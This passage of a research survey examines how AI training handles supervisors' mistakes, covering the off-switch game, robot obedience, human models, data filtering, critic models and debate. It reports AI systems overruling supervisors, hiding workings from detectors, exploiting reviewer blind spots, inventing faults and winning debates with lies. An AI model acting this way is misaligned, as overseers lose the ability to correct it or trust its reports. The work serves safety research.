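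For practical use, they propose building the substitute from a large language model. The model reads a full record of what an AI did, and its internal activations serve as the true features. A second, adapted version of the model reads only what the supervisors saw, and its activations serve as the believed features. Developers train a linear function to predict people's ratings from the adapted version's activations, then apply the same function to the original model's activations, which represent what actually happened.

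In terms of the diamond vault example, developers would build a human simulator on purpose, learn people's values from it, and then replace it with the part of the system that tracks the truth. The hard step is to give the adapted version the same blind spots as the supervisors. Lang and Forré suggest prompting it to think like a typical evaluator, training it further, or using an earlier and less capable version of the same model. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and report no experiments. A model told to think like a person may still represent the truth internally. If it registers a security flaw that the reviewers missed, training will pair that flaw with a high rating, and the linear function will learn that flaws are acceptable.

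Developers can avoid this difficulty in the simplest case, where the supervisors lack information but not skill. They can train the reward model on the supervisors' ratings while showing it only what the supervisors saw, then give it the full record when it scores the AI's behaviour.

### Behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Lang and Forré assume that the system starts with a good enough belief model. A system could instead try to learn people's mistakes and values jointly from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible without further assumptions.

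They divide a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the actions. Three explanations then fit any behaviour whatsoever:

- The person wants nothing and acts by a fixed rule.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do and always picks the worst available action.

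Every reward function fits a person's behaviour when combined with a suitable planner. Further observation would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. An AI that picks one of these reward functions and pursues it may do very badly by the person's real values. Whatever the AI does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

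When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help either. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and by that measure the three explanations above are all about as simple as any explanation can be. The correct explanation also has a mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite of their real aims and plans in the opposite way. Describing it adds only two minus signs to the program. In the robot-hand example, the mirror image would be that viewers dislike grasping and give high scores to what they dislike.

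They also argue, but do not prove, that any account people would accept as reasonable is more complex than the three bad ones, because it would have to be so detailed. For instance, an irrelevant number can change how much people are willing to pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account would have to specify how much stronger.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the project is hopeless. People constantly judge when others are making mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and an AI would need some of them too. With them, separating what people want from how they plan would also help to define exploitation. On this account, an AI may be manipulating people when it steers them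 into situations in which they act very badly by their own standards.

So the theorem restricts where knowledge of people's errors can come from, but it does not refute the first view. Behaviour that fits a theory of error is not enough evidence for it, so developers also need cases where they know the truth independently, or assumptions they are willing to defend.

### Learning the mistakes from examples

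Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried both. They simulated people moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carry rewards or penalties. Some were too confident that their moves would succeed, some were not confident enough, some could not see far ahead, and some gave in to small rewards on the way to large ones. The researchers also simulated a version of each kind with random noise added. A neural network had to learn how these people plan and infer from that what they want. The researchers then measured how much reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued those inferred wants.

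In one method, the researchers trained a network on 7,000 examples with the true rewards included, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The other method used no true rewards. Instead, the researchers assumed that people are close to rational and started with a network trained to plan almost perfectly. For comparison, they also trained networks under the assumption that the person was either perfectly rational or noisily rational.

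| Method | Share of the maximum reward, on average |
|---|---|
| Learn the biases, with some true rewards given | 89.5% |
| Learn the biases, starting from near-rational planning | 86.4% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Learn the biases with no such help | 2.6% |

The last row shows in practice what Armstrong and Mindermann proved. Without true rewards or a starting assumption, the network found explanations that fit people's behaviour but were useless for working out what they wanted. With either one, learning the biases did better on average than assuming a standard theory.

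The network was a poor planner, and it lost about as much reward through bad planning as it gained from learning. When the people were perfectly rational, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, while the network that had seen true rewards recovered 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data. Networks are much stronger today, so the planning loss may matter less than it did in 2019, but a stronger network would still need true rewards or a starting assumption.

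The methods also assume that a person has the same biases across similar tasks. Otherwise, knowing the rewards in one task would not help identify the person's mistakes in the next. This is a strong assumption because people may use different shortcuts for different kinds of work.

Shah became less convinced that this line of research matters, and told Filan in the interview that he would not bet on the paper mattering for the safety of very capable AI. He still expected such systems to infer what people want, but mostly from other sources. An AI asked to design a city could read about earlier cities, survey the people who will live there, and show its plans to the person in charge. If that person objected, the AI could explain what it had assumed they wanted and change the plan. In this picture, explicit correction is a small part of a longer exchange with the supervisor.

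### How accurate the account of people has to be

No account of human error will be exact, so the first view depends on the effect of small inaccuracies. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this effect in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* and reached two very different answers.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove that, for tasks with a continuous range of actions, an assumed model of human behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the true one and still, in the worst case, lead to a large error about what people want. Their proof uses a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs from the assumed model only at the exact actions in the data. They think such a person is unlikely to exist.

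The good news needs a further condition, which holds, roughly, if making an outcome more valuable never has opposite effects at different points. Once someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, a further increase in the value of chocolate should not make them switch to vanilla. Under the precise version of this condition,

average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × average error in the account of people

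where c measures how strongly the condition holds. The error on the right is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, in this case the person's true probabilities of acting and the assumed ones. Halving it halves the limit on the left. The condition seems natural, but the researchers found a simple navigation task that violates it.

Hong and colleagues then checked whether the pattern holds in practice. In simulations, they made people too confident in their control over events or not concerned enough about the future, and small errors in the model of these people led to small errors in the inferred values. The researchers also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then tried to infer the landing pad's location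 from the program's behaviour. The inferred location became more accurate as they moved step by step from assuming a nearly perfect pilot to using the model of the real players.

This is encouraging, because it suggests that even partial progress in understanding supervisors' errors will help. It does not remove the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann found, because Hong and colleagues assume from the start that the data determine the values uniquely once the account of people is right. The error on the right of the formula also compares true and assumed behaviour at the person's true values, which the system is still trying to learn. Developers can measure this error in an experiment where they set the goal themselves, as with the landing pad, but not in ordinary use. The robot-hand ratings would look the same whether developers had assumed a conviction of 50% or 95%.

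### When an AI should overrule its supervisor

So far, the AI has used its knowledge of errors to interpret feedback. It could also use that knowledge to decide whether to obey. The off-switch game, a small decision problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, shows how these two uses are connected. In the game, an AI can carry out a proposed action at once or defer to a supervisor, who either lets it proceed or switches it off.

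Suppose the AI thinks that the action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A supervisor who never errs would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring would be worth 0.9. Now suppose that the supervisor makes the wrong decision with probability e. The AI gets the good result only if the action is good and the supervisor allows it, and it gets the bad result if the action is bad and the supervisor fails to stop it:

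value of deferring = 0.9 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × e = 0.9 − e

Deferring is better only if e is below 0.1, which is the AI's own chance of being wrong about the action. In general, an AI that reasons this way defers only to supervisors it believes err less often than it does. An AI that is 99% sure of its action will defer only to a supervisor it believes errs less than 1% of the time.

The kind of error also matters. If the supervisor allows every action, good or bad, the AI gets 0.8, the same as it would by acting at once. Missed dangers alone therefore never make deferring worse than acting. Deferring is worse only when the supervisor blocks too many good actions. Here, that means more than one in nine, even if the supervisor catches every bad one. An AI that overrules its supervisor for this reason is betting that the supervisor's objections are mistaken.

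Higher stakes favour deferring. If a bad result is worth −10 instead of −1, acting at once has an average value of −0.1, which is worse than doing nothing. Deferring is worth 0.9 − 1.9e, which is better than doing nothing as long as the supervisor's error rate, e, is below about 47%.

The calculation is only as good as the AI's two estimates. Suppose the AI is 90% sure that its action is good and thinks that the supervisor errs 15% of the time. It will then act rather than defer. But if it has misunderstood what the supervisor values, and such actions are good only 60% of the time, acting is worth 0.2 on average, while deferring would have been worth 0.45. The two estimates may also be wrong for the same reason. An AI that misunderstands what people want will see their correct decisions as errors, and so become more confident in itself and less willing to defer.

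*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a longer version of the problem, in which a person gives a robot a series of orders. The person knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong thing. The robot learns the person's preferences from the orders and may ignore any of them. If it correctly models how the person chooses orders, it can always do at least as well as a robot that obeys every order, and it will obey every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Over time it learns to follow only the best orders. Disobedience eventually helps most with people who make many mistakes, although the robot learns their preferences more slowly.

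These results change when the robot's model of the person is wrong. Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeys less than it should if its model leaves out something the person cares about, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant things. For example, a coffee robot might assume that customers care only about how much coffee they get. It would expect customers who like coffee to want the large cup and those who dislike it to want the small one, so it would treat every order for a medium cup as a mistake, even if the customer wanted less caffeine.

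How the robot learns also matters. One method is to adopt whichever preferences make the orders so far most probable. If the person is noisily rational, a robot using this method will follow a first order whenever that order would be best under some set of preferences it can represent. Its actions also stay the same if it misjudges how rational the person is. The robot that is best in theory averages over all the preferences that might explain the orders. Its actions can change if it makes the same misjudgment, and it may refuse even the first order.

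The first robot should almost always follow a first order. If it finds that it would refuse, Milli and colleagues argue, its account of what the person cares about is probably missing something, and it should obey. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience while their accounts of people are imperfect.

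## The second view: keep knowledge of people out of the system

The first view's methods all give an AI an account of how its supervisors make mistakes, which the AI could also use to fool them. Some researchers would therefore rather build systems that know little about people. The standard case for this is *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), an essay by Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They wanted more practical work on safety methods that do without human models, because almost all the engineering work of the time relied on them, but they did not ask the field to give up such models.

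They use "human model" to mean a system's account of how people think or judge, such as a network that predicts whether people will approve of an outcome. A supervisor model is one kind of human model. They worry mainly that a system can fit people's approval so closely that it no longer follows what people would want on reflection.

### The independent audit

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine developers who want a very capable AI to design a new city's public transport. The developers first run it in isolation on made-up city data, then on stranger data to see whether it still works well. The designs look reasonable, and the AI supplies arguments and measurements to support them. The developers must then decide whether to let it design the real system.

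Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the designs more if the AI had no model of humans. The developers' check relies on human judgement, so an AI that can predict that judgement has in effect seen the check in advance. A student's test score shows fairly well what they know if they learned the material, but if they practised on past tests instead, a high score may only show skill at passing tests.

Bayes' rule makes the argument more exact. Suppose two AIs each produce 100 designs, 50 of them good. One knows nothing about the reviewers, while the other knows what they look for and can make a bad design look right.

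| | AI without a human model | AI with a human model |
|---|---|---|
| Good designs approved | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Bad designs approved | 5 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Chance that an approved design is good | 90% | 60% |

Approval raises the chance that a design is good from 50% to 90% for one AI, but only to 60% for the other. In general,

odds that an approved design is good = odds before review × (share of good designs approved / share of bad designs approved)

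The reviewers' false positive rate is the share of bad designs they approve. It is 10% for the AI without a human model, so approval multiplies the odds that a design is good by 9. For the other AI it is 60%, so approval multiplies those odds by only 1.5. If an AI could make every bad design as convincing as a good one, the developers would learn nothing from review.

This calculation assumes that both AIs are equally good designers, but an AI that understands people might design better transport for them. For its approved designs to be as trustworthy as the other AI's, about 86% of its designs would have to be good before review.

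People also want not to be fooled, and an AI that had learned this wish correctly would not exploit its knowledge of the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant reply that developers would then rely on the AI having learned it correctly, which is the sort of thing the review was supposed to check.

### Selection inside and outside training

Even an AI that knows nothing about its reviewers may fool them. When developers notice a flawed design, they will probably reject it, change the system and try again. This process unintentionally selects for designs whose flaws they miss. Suppose a system can only produce bad designs and reviewers catch 90% of them. A single design has a 10% chance of getting through. If the developers try ten versions, the chance that at least one gets through is about 65%, assuming that the attempts are independent.

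Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They consider it less worrying than in-loop optimisation, where the system itself favours outputs that its model of humans predicts people will like. In-loop optimisation creates a stronger bias towards fooling people because the selection happens far more often. Developers might discard ten versions of a system, while a training run can score millions of outputs.

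By this standard, RLHF is a risky design because its reward model is a human model, and training relies on it for every output it scores. But if people scored every output themselves instead, the pressure to exploit their mistakes would remain. The robot hand learned to hover from scores alone, and later evidence also suggests that exploitation can arise without a detailed model of the supervisor.

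### Bugs, and how close modelling is to manipulation

Developers may have a correct theory of safe AI and still implement it wrongly, so Kumar and Garrabrant want every system that resembles the intended design to be safe too. Suppose developers mean to build an AI for one limited task but accidentally build one that pursues a goal without limit. They would be better off if that goal concerned abstract puzzles rather than human preferences, because a single wrong sign in the code for human preferences could make the AI pursue whatever people most want to avoid.

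A good account of human psychology would also help an AI hide its activity, find loopholes that people will overlook, or manipulate them. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a system that models people accurately is close in design to one that uses the same knowledge to manipulate them. They also worry that outsiders could make threats against the values of an AI that cares about what people care about, and that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer. Because people pursue goals, a system that models them may also be more likely to develop parts that pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think the increase in risk is small.

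Garrabrant later said that the essay had left out his strongest reason. In a 2021 conversation with Shah, he explained that he cared most about whether people could see what a system was doing. With enough work, researchers might learn to tell from an AI's internal workings whether it is thinking about physics or about people. He had no hope that they could tell whether an AI was modelling people for legitimate reasons or to manipulate them. A ban on all modelling of people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on misusing it.

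This argument is stronger than the one from closeness in design. Correction and exploitation draw on the same knowledge, so finding that knowledge inside an AI would not show which of the two it was doing. Finding none would be more reassuring, if the search was reliable.

### Hiding people from an AI that answers questions

Developers could also withhold knowledge of people for a narrower purpose, to make an AI answer honestly. In the vault example, a human simulator answers as a person would, which requires information about people. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), Christiano considered withholding that information.

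An AI that has learned to predict people for some other purpose could reuse that knowledge to predict which answers they will accept. An AI that knew nothing about people couldn't do this. But Christiano expects some information to leak in practice, since anything people make reveals something about how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. Even if all other information were hidden, an AI could learn how people see the world from its question-answering training, because every label is evidence of what the labeller believed.

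Christiano objects more broadly that such a method relies on "security through obscurity", since it has to keep a fixed set of facts from a system that is getting better at working things out. He prefers methods that would still work if the AI had a good model of people and of its own training. He might return to the idea if other approaches failed, because his particular arguments for why honest answers are hard to train don't hold if the information is hidden.

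One entry to the Alignment Research Center's 2022 prize proposed "mind-blindness", which penalises an AI for carrying knowledge of people instead of trying to keep that knowledge from it. Developers first train a separate network to predict what a person would answer. A detector then tries to reconstruct that network's internal activity from that of the reporter, the part of the AI trained to answer questions. Training rewards the reporter for correct answers and penalises it whenever the detector succeeds. The entrant argued that a dishonest reporter would find it hard to simulate a person while hiding every sign of doing so.

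The judges had a counterexample to proposals of this kind, in which a human simulator scrambles its own workings so that they no longer resemble any known predictor of people. Scrambling makes the simulator more complicated, but training may still select it if predicting people is much simpler than honestly translating the AI's knowledge.

The discussion under Christiano's post raised a related measurement problem. Developers might train a second network to extract facts about people from the AI, and penalise the AI when the network succeeds. But the network could learn the facts itself during training, so its success would be weak evidence that the AI knows them. If developers prevent this by keeping the network small or its training short, the AI may be able to hide what it knows.

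### Systems that only do science

A more direct way to follow Kumar and Garrabrant's advice is to choose tasks that require little knowledge of people. A program can learn the board game Go by playing against itself, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. Garrabrant thought it plausible that a very capable AI confined to science and engineering would be much easier to make safe than one that works with people. He saw a smaller but non-negligible chance that such systems would be enough to get the world through the arrival of advanced AI.

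Systems of this kind already exist on a small scale. The UK AI Security Institute describes specialised biological models in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). These models are trained mainly on biological data and are smaller than the leading language models. They are driving rapid advances in biotechnology, but they can't be used for tasks such as planning a city.

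Kumar and Garrabrant concede that this approach has several drawbacks. Someone has to turn vague human aims into exact tasks that make no reference to people, and exact specifications usually leave out something people care about. Even a system that solved a technical problem, such as proving theorems or building things atom by atom, would leave open how to use the solution to make the future better. Information about people also leaks into tasks that seem unrelated to them. Puzzles carry traces of the people who designed them, and a transport system exists to serve people. Imitating human thinking may also be the best way to perform well at many tasks, in which case systems that avoid it will be less competitive.

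Shah agreed that an AI that had never learned much about people would be less likely to trick them. His main objection was that people could no longer supervise how the AI thinks. Suppose developers reward a physics AI only for predictions that match experiments. The AI learns little about people from these rewards, but it may reach its predictions by methods that nobody understands or would want. If people also rate its reasoning, they can guide those methods, but the AI then learns how people judge reasoning. Shah guessed that these ratings would give a physics AI ten times as much information about people, though he admitted the number was made up. For a sales AI, they might add only 1%, because it has to know about people anyway.

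Garrabrant accepted that keeping an AI ignorant of people has its own danger, since an AI that has to learn to reason without human guidance may reason in alien ways. He was not sure which danger was greater and wanted researchers to work on both. Shah thought the approach with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. He also expected a science-only AI to become more dangerous than the alternative if it grew far more capable than people. If it had goals of its own, it would have a reason to learn about people and could do so quickly. Shah still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

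Their disagreement depends largely on how well people will be able to inspect an AI's thinking. If people can catch manipulation as it forms, oversight is worthwhile even though the AI learns about its supervisors from it. Otherwise, the AI may gain that knowledge without the supervisors gaining much control.

### What developers can filter from a language model

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are language models trained on human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant expected such training to produce human models far more readily than training in an artificial environment would. No filter could remove all knowledge of people from human writing, but researchers have recently taken up a narrower version of the idea, in which developers remove text about how they train, test and monitor AI systems.

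Filtering works well for narrow technical subjects. In 2025 Anthropic used a classifier to remove information about weapons from its training data, then trained models from scratch on what remained. The models knew less about the harmful subjects and kept their other abilities. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that this ignorance can last even when someone later tries to train the knowledge back in. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies filters that remove individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, instead of whole documents. Such filters could matter for facts about supervisors, which may appear in passing in documents about something else.

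O'Brien, Kitts, Tice and Westover, of Geodesic Research and Redwood Research, have applied the method to knowledge that would help a model escape control. They trained language models from scratch, some with and some without text about how an AI might subvert its overseers and how to defend against this. The filtered models knew much less about subversion but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. This addresses one practical worry, that filtering would also remove the machine learning knowledge a model needs to be useful in AI research.

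In November 2026 Cameron Tice argued for a similar filter in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them*. He wants developers to consider removing details of specific training environments, tests and oversight mechanisms from the data of potentially dangerous models. He points to recent models that reason about such things unprompted. GLM-5.3 has considered how its actions during training could affect its later behaviour, and Mythos 5.2 has reasoned in detail about how a particular training algorithm reinforces some behaviours over others. Tice expects filtering to make metagaming (reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task itself) less useful to a model. He is confident that filtering would help somewhat, but says his reasons rest heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. Geodesic is now running experiments.

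The supply of such text keeps growing. O'Brien notes that without filtering, future models will train on detailed post-mortems of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He is unsure how much this would help a misaligned model.

A filtered model can still learn the missing facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that their models could use the removed information when it appeared in the text they were given. An AI agent that can search the web or read its developers' files may therefore find and use a description of the monitoring system while it works. Christiano pointed out that training is another source, because each reward carries information about the person or system that gave it.

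A model may also be able to work out what the filter removed. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted an AI's knowledge to have low mutual information with human preferences, meaning that one would reveal little about the other. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that complete filtering brings the mutual information between a trained model and the removed data to zero. However, the remaining data may still support the task the developers wanted to prevent. The proof also assumes that the removed and remaining data are independent. Text about evaluators is not independent of other human writing, since the same kinds of people produce both, so filtering it out would probably achieve less than the theorem describes.

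Filtering out behaviour is harder still. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied models trained on answers written by another model. They found that removing the examples that show an unwanted behaviour often fails to remove the behaviour. For two behaviours, confusion about the date and blackmail in an artificial test, they found small sets of prompts where dropping the examples made no difference, but having a different model write the answers removed the behaviour. Developers who want to stop a model from tailoring its answers to the grader may therefore be unable to find all the data that teaches it to do so.

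Adding text to the training data may improve a model's behaviour more than removing text does. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments on language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Extra documents about AI systems that behave well reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. According to O'Brien, removing almost all discussion of AI brought only a modest improvement in a simple test, so the researchers did not make filtering a central recommendation. The experiments tested whether models take on the character their training data gives to AI, not whether they can predict their supervisors.

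For language models, the independent audit is most of what remains of the second view. Developers cannot keep general knowledge of people out of a model, but they can keep the details of a particular check out of its training data and avoid using that check's results as a training reward. In the transport example, this would mean bringing in reviewers whose methods the AI had never seen. Its general knowledge of people would still help it make bad designs look good, but it would lack the details of what these reviewers look for.

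The same secrecy makes correction harder. If a coding assistant doesn't know that its reviewers never test what happens when two users save a file at once, it cannot warn them that they have missed a fault there.

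## The third view: reward AI systems for exposing errors

A coding assistant that knows what its reviewers never test could warn them, and on the third view, developers should reward it for doing so. Under ordinary RLHF, an AI gets more reward when its supervisors' blind spot hides a fault in its work. Developers can try to reverse this by training a critic, an AI that describes the faults in another AI's work, and rewarding it for each fault the supervisors would otherwise have missed.

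Suppose reviewers working without help find 90% of spelling mistakes but only 10% of the faults that occur when two users save a file at once. If a critic earns one point for each fault it reports that the reviewers would have missed, it earns an average of 0.1 points for reporting a spelling mistake and 0.9 for reporting a file-saving fault. The critic therefore benefits from an accurate model of the reviewers, which helps it look for the kinds of faults they are most likely to miss.

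No developer can reward a critic in exactly this way, because that would require knowing which reported faults are real. In ordinary use, a supervisor has to decide which ones are real, and the critic is supposed to expose that same supervisor's mistakes.

### Who scores the critic

The third view relies on the hope that people can check a reported fault more easily than they can find it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bug in a program. The paper's critic models learned by imitating critiques that people had written, so training did not reward them for convincing anyone.

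McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, added a reward for exposing errors. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The same contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code, rating whether each critique caught the bug, whether it invented other bugs or raised trivial complaints, and how helpful it was overall. The researchers then used RLHF to train the critic, called CriticGPT, to write critiques with high overall ratings.

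The inserted bug gives the raters one fact they can be sure of. Without it, they agreed with each other less, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. But a critique usually contains several claims, and the raters have to check the rest without help.

This leaves room for invented faults. Suppose a critic earns 1 point when a supervisor accepts a reported fault and loses a fixed penalty when the supervisor rejects it:

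average score = chance of acceptance − penalty × chance of rejection

The table uses invented chances of acceptance.

| Reported fault | Chance of acceptance | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, easy to confirm | 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Real, hard to confirm | 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Invented, easy to check | 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
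| Invented, in a blind spot | 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

Without a penalty, the critic has an incentive to make every report. A penalty of 3 removes the incentive to invent faults, but it also trains the critic not to report real faults that supervisors find hard to confirm, which are the ones they most need to hear about. No size of penalty can encourage reports of those real faults while discouraging the invented ones in the last row, because supervisors accept the invented ones more often. Trivial faults pose a similar but smaller problem. They are real, easy to confirm and easy to produce in large numbers, so they earn a lot of reward unless the supervisor also marks them down for being trivial.

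McAleese and colleagues found that their critic models invented far more bugs and made far more trivial complaints than people did, although training reduced the rate compared with ordinary ChatGPT. Critics that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, partly because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include a real bug. The researchers built a search method that lets developers choose between longer critiques and more accurate ones, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

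Developers could use an AI judge instead of a person to check the critic, but AI judges may share flaws with each other and with the critic.

### What critics have done for reviewers

In Saunders and colleagues' main experiment, reviewers listed as many faults as they could find in short summaries of a text. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the AI. In a third of the summaries, the human writer had deliberately planted a subtle flaw and recorded what it was. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques.

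The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the other faults that reviewers reported were valid. With AI help, reviewers reported more valid faults per summary, 0.96 compared with 0.62, but the valid share hardly changed, at 71% with help and 73% without it. These figures imply that reviewers with help also accepted more invalid faults, about 0.39 per summary compared with 0.23.

Saunders and colleagues also found that a model could often recognise a flawed answer without being able to explain the flaw. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap between recognising flaws and explaining them did not clearly shrink. A critic can therefore fail to explain an error to its supervisors even when it has no incentive to mislead them.

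McAleese and colleagues gave their critics a harder task, finding bugs in code. The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters who weren't told the source of each critique preferred the AI's to a person's in 63% of cases. People who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. They also deleted some of the bugs it had invented, but their reviews still contained more invented bugs than reviews written without AI.

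In another test, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that one contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating was similarly low only 6% of the time.

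The critic had picked out the answers in the first group, so part of the difference comes from its choice of what to flag. That selection is useful in itself. But these tasks had no answer key, and the 24% counts problems that reviewers accepted, some of which the critic may have invented. McAleese and colleagues add that critics may remove some human biases from training data and introduce new ones that are just as consistent.

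### Debate

Debate rewards a second AI for refuting the first one's false claims, including claims about faults that don't exist. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. Neither debater has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer.

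Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one line of argument, but if both debaters are strong, each reply is the best available, and the judge can infer that the omitted arguments would not have changed the result.

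This can save the judge a lot of work. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below a million and how many are in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 splits the dispute is about a single number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters argue optimally, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle every question in a class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in any board game of limited length.

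Whether debate works with people depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose a true answer beats the best available lie with probability w. Two truthful debaters each win half the time. If one switches to lying, it wins with probability 1 − w, so lying improves its chances only if w is below 50%.

The condition has to hold for every kind of question that the debaters can recognise, because a good average can hide a kind on which lies usually win. Suppose the truth wins 95% of debates on four fifths of questions and 20% on the rest, for an average of 80%. Debaters that model their supervisor well would learn to tell the truth on the first group and lie on the second, where a lie beats the truth four times out of five.

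Irving and colleagues discuss a blind spot that could have this effect. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be hard to beat. As remedies, they suggest using several judges, selecting better ones, training them, or avoiding questions that people judge badly. Several judges would help only if they did not all believe the same falsehood.

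"AI Safety via Debate" tested the game on images of handwritten digits, with a neural network as the judge. The judge saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each revealed three pixels, chosen by a search program, and could not misreport them. The judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of images. When the judge saw only four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

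These results come from games in which the liar had to name its false digit at the start. When it could change that digit during the game, the honest player won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

Lies still worked particularly well when a player passed off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because players could reveal only bright pixels. An honest player could have disproved an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would be bright, but the rules did not allow it. The search found this blind spot without modeling what the judge believed, just as the robot hand had found the camera angle.

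### Flaws that neither side can find

The PSPACE proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions, and in *Debate update* (2020) they described what goes wrong when debaters lack that power. They had already found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, to stop a debater from changing what an ambiguous statement meant, they let the opponent question a copy of that debater who did not know how the debate had continued. But they had no remedy for arguments that contain a flaw neither side can locate, which they call obfuscated arguments.

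For example, two debaters might argue about whether a number has factors when it is the product of two very large primes. A quick test proves that it has factors but does not reveal them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, divides all possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which one. If the argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, checking a random step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

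Barnes and Christiano describe a general method for building such arguments. The liar picks a subclaim that would support its answer and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, it is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

A judge who distrusted all long arguments would reject some honest ones, which can also have many steps that all have to hold. Whether or not a long argument is honest, one debater says a flaw is unlikely, the other says there must be one somewhere, and almost every step the judge checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to survive a few. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support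 them.

One reply is to replace the short debate with *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that the side arguing for the correct answer then earns more reward on average, even with limited computing power. But the written argument is long. For a large program, the AI would have to document how every piece of the code works and why.

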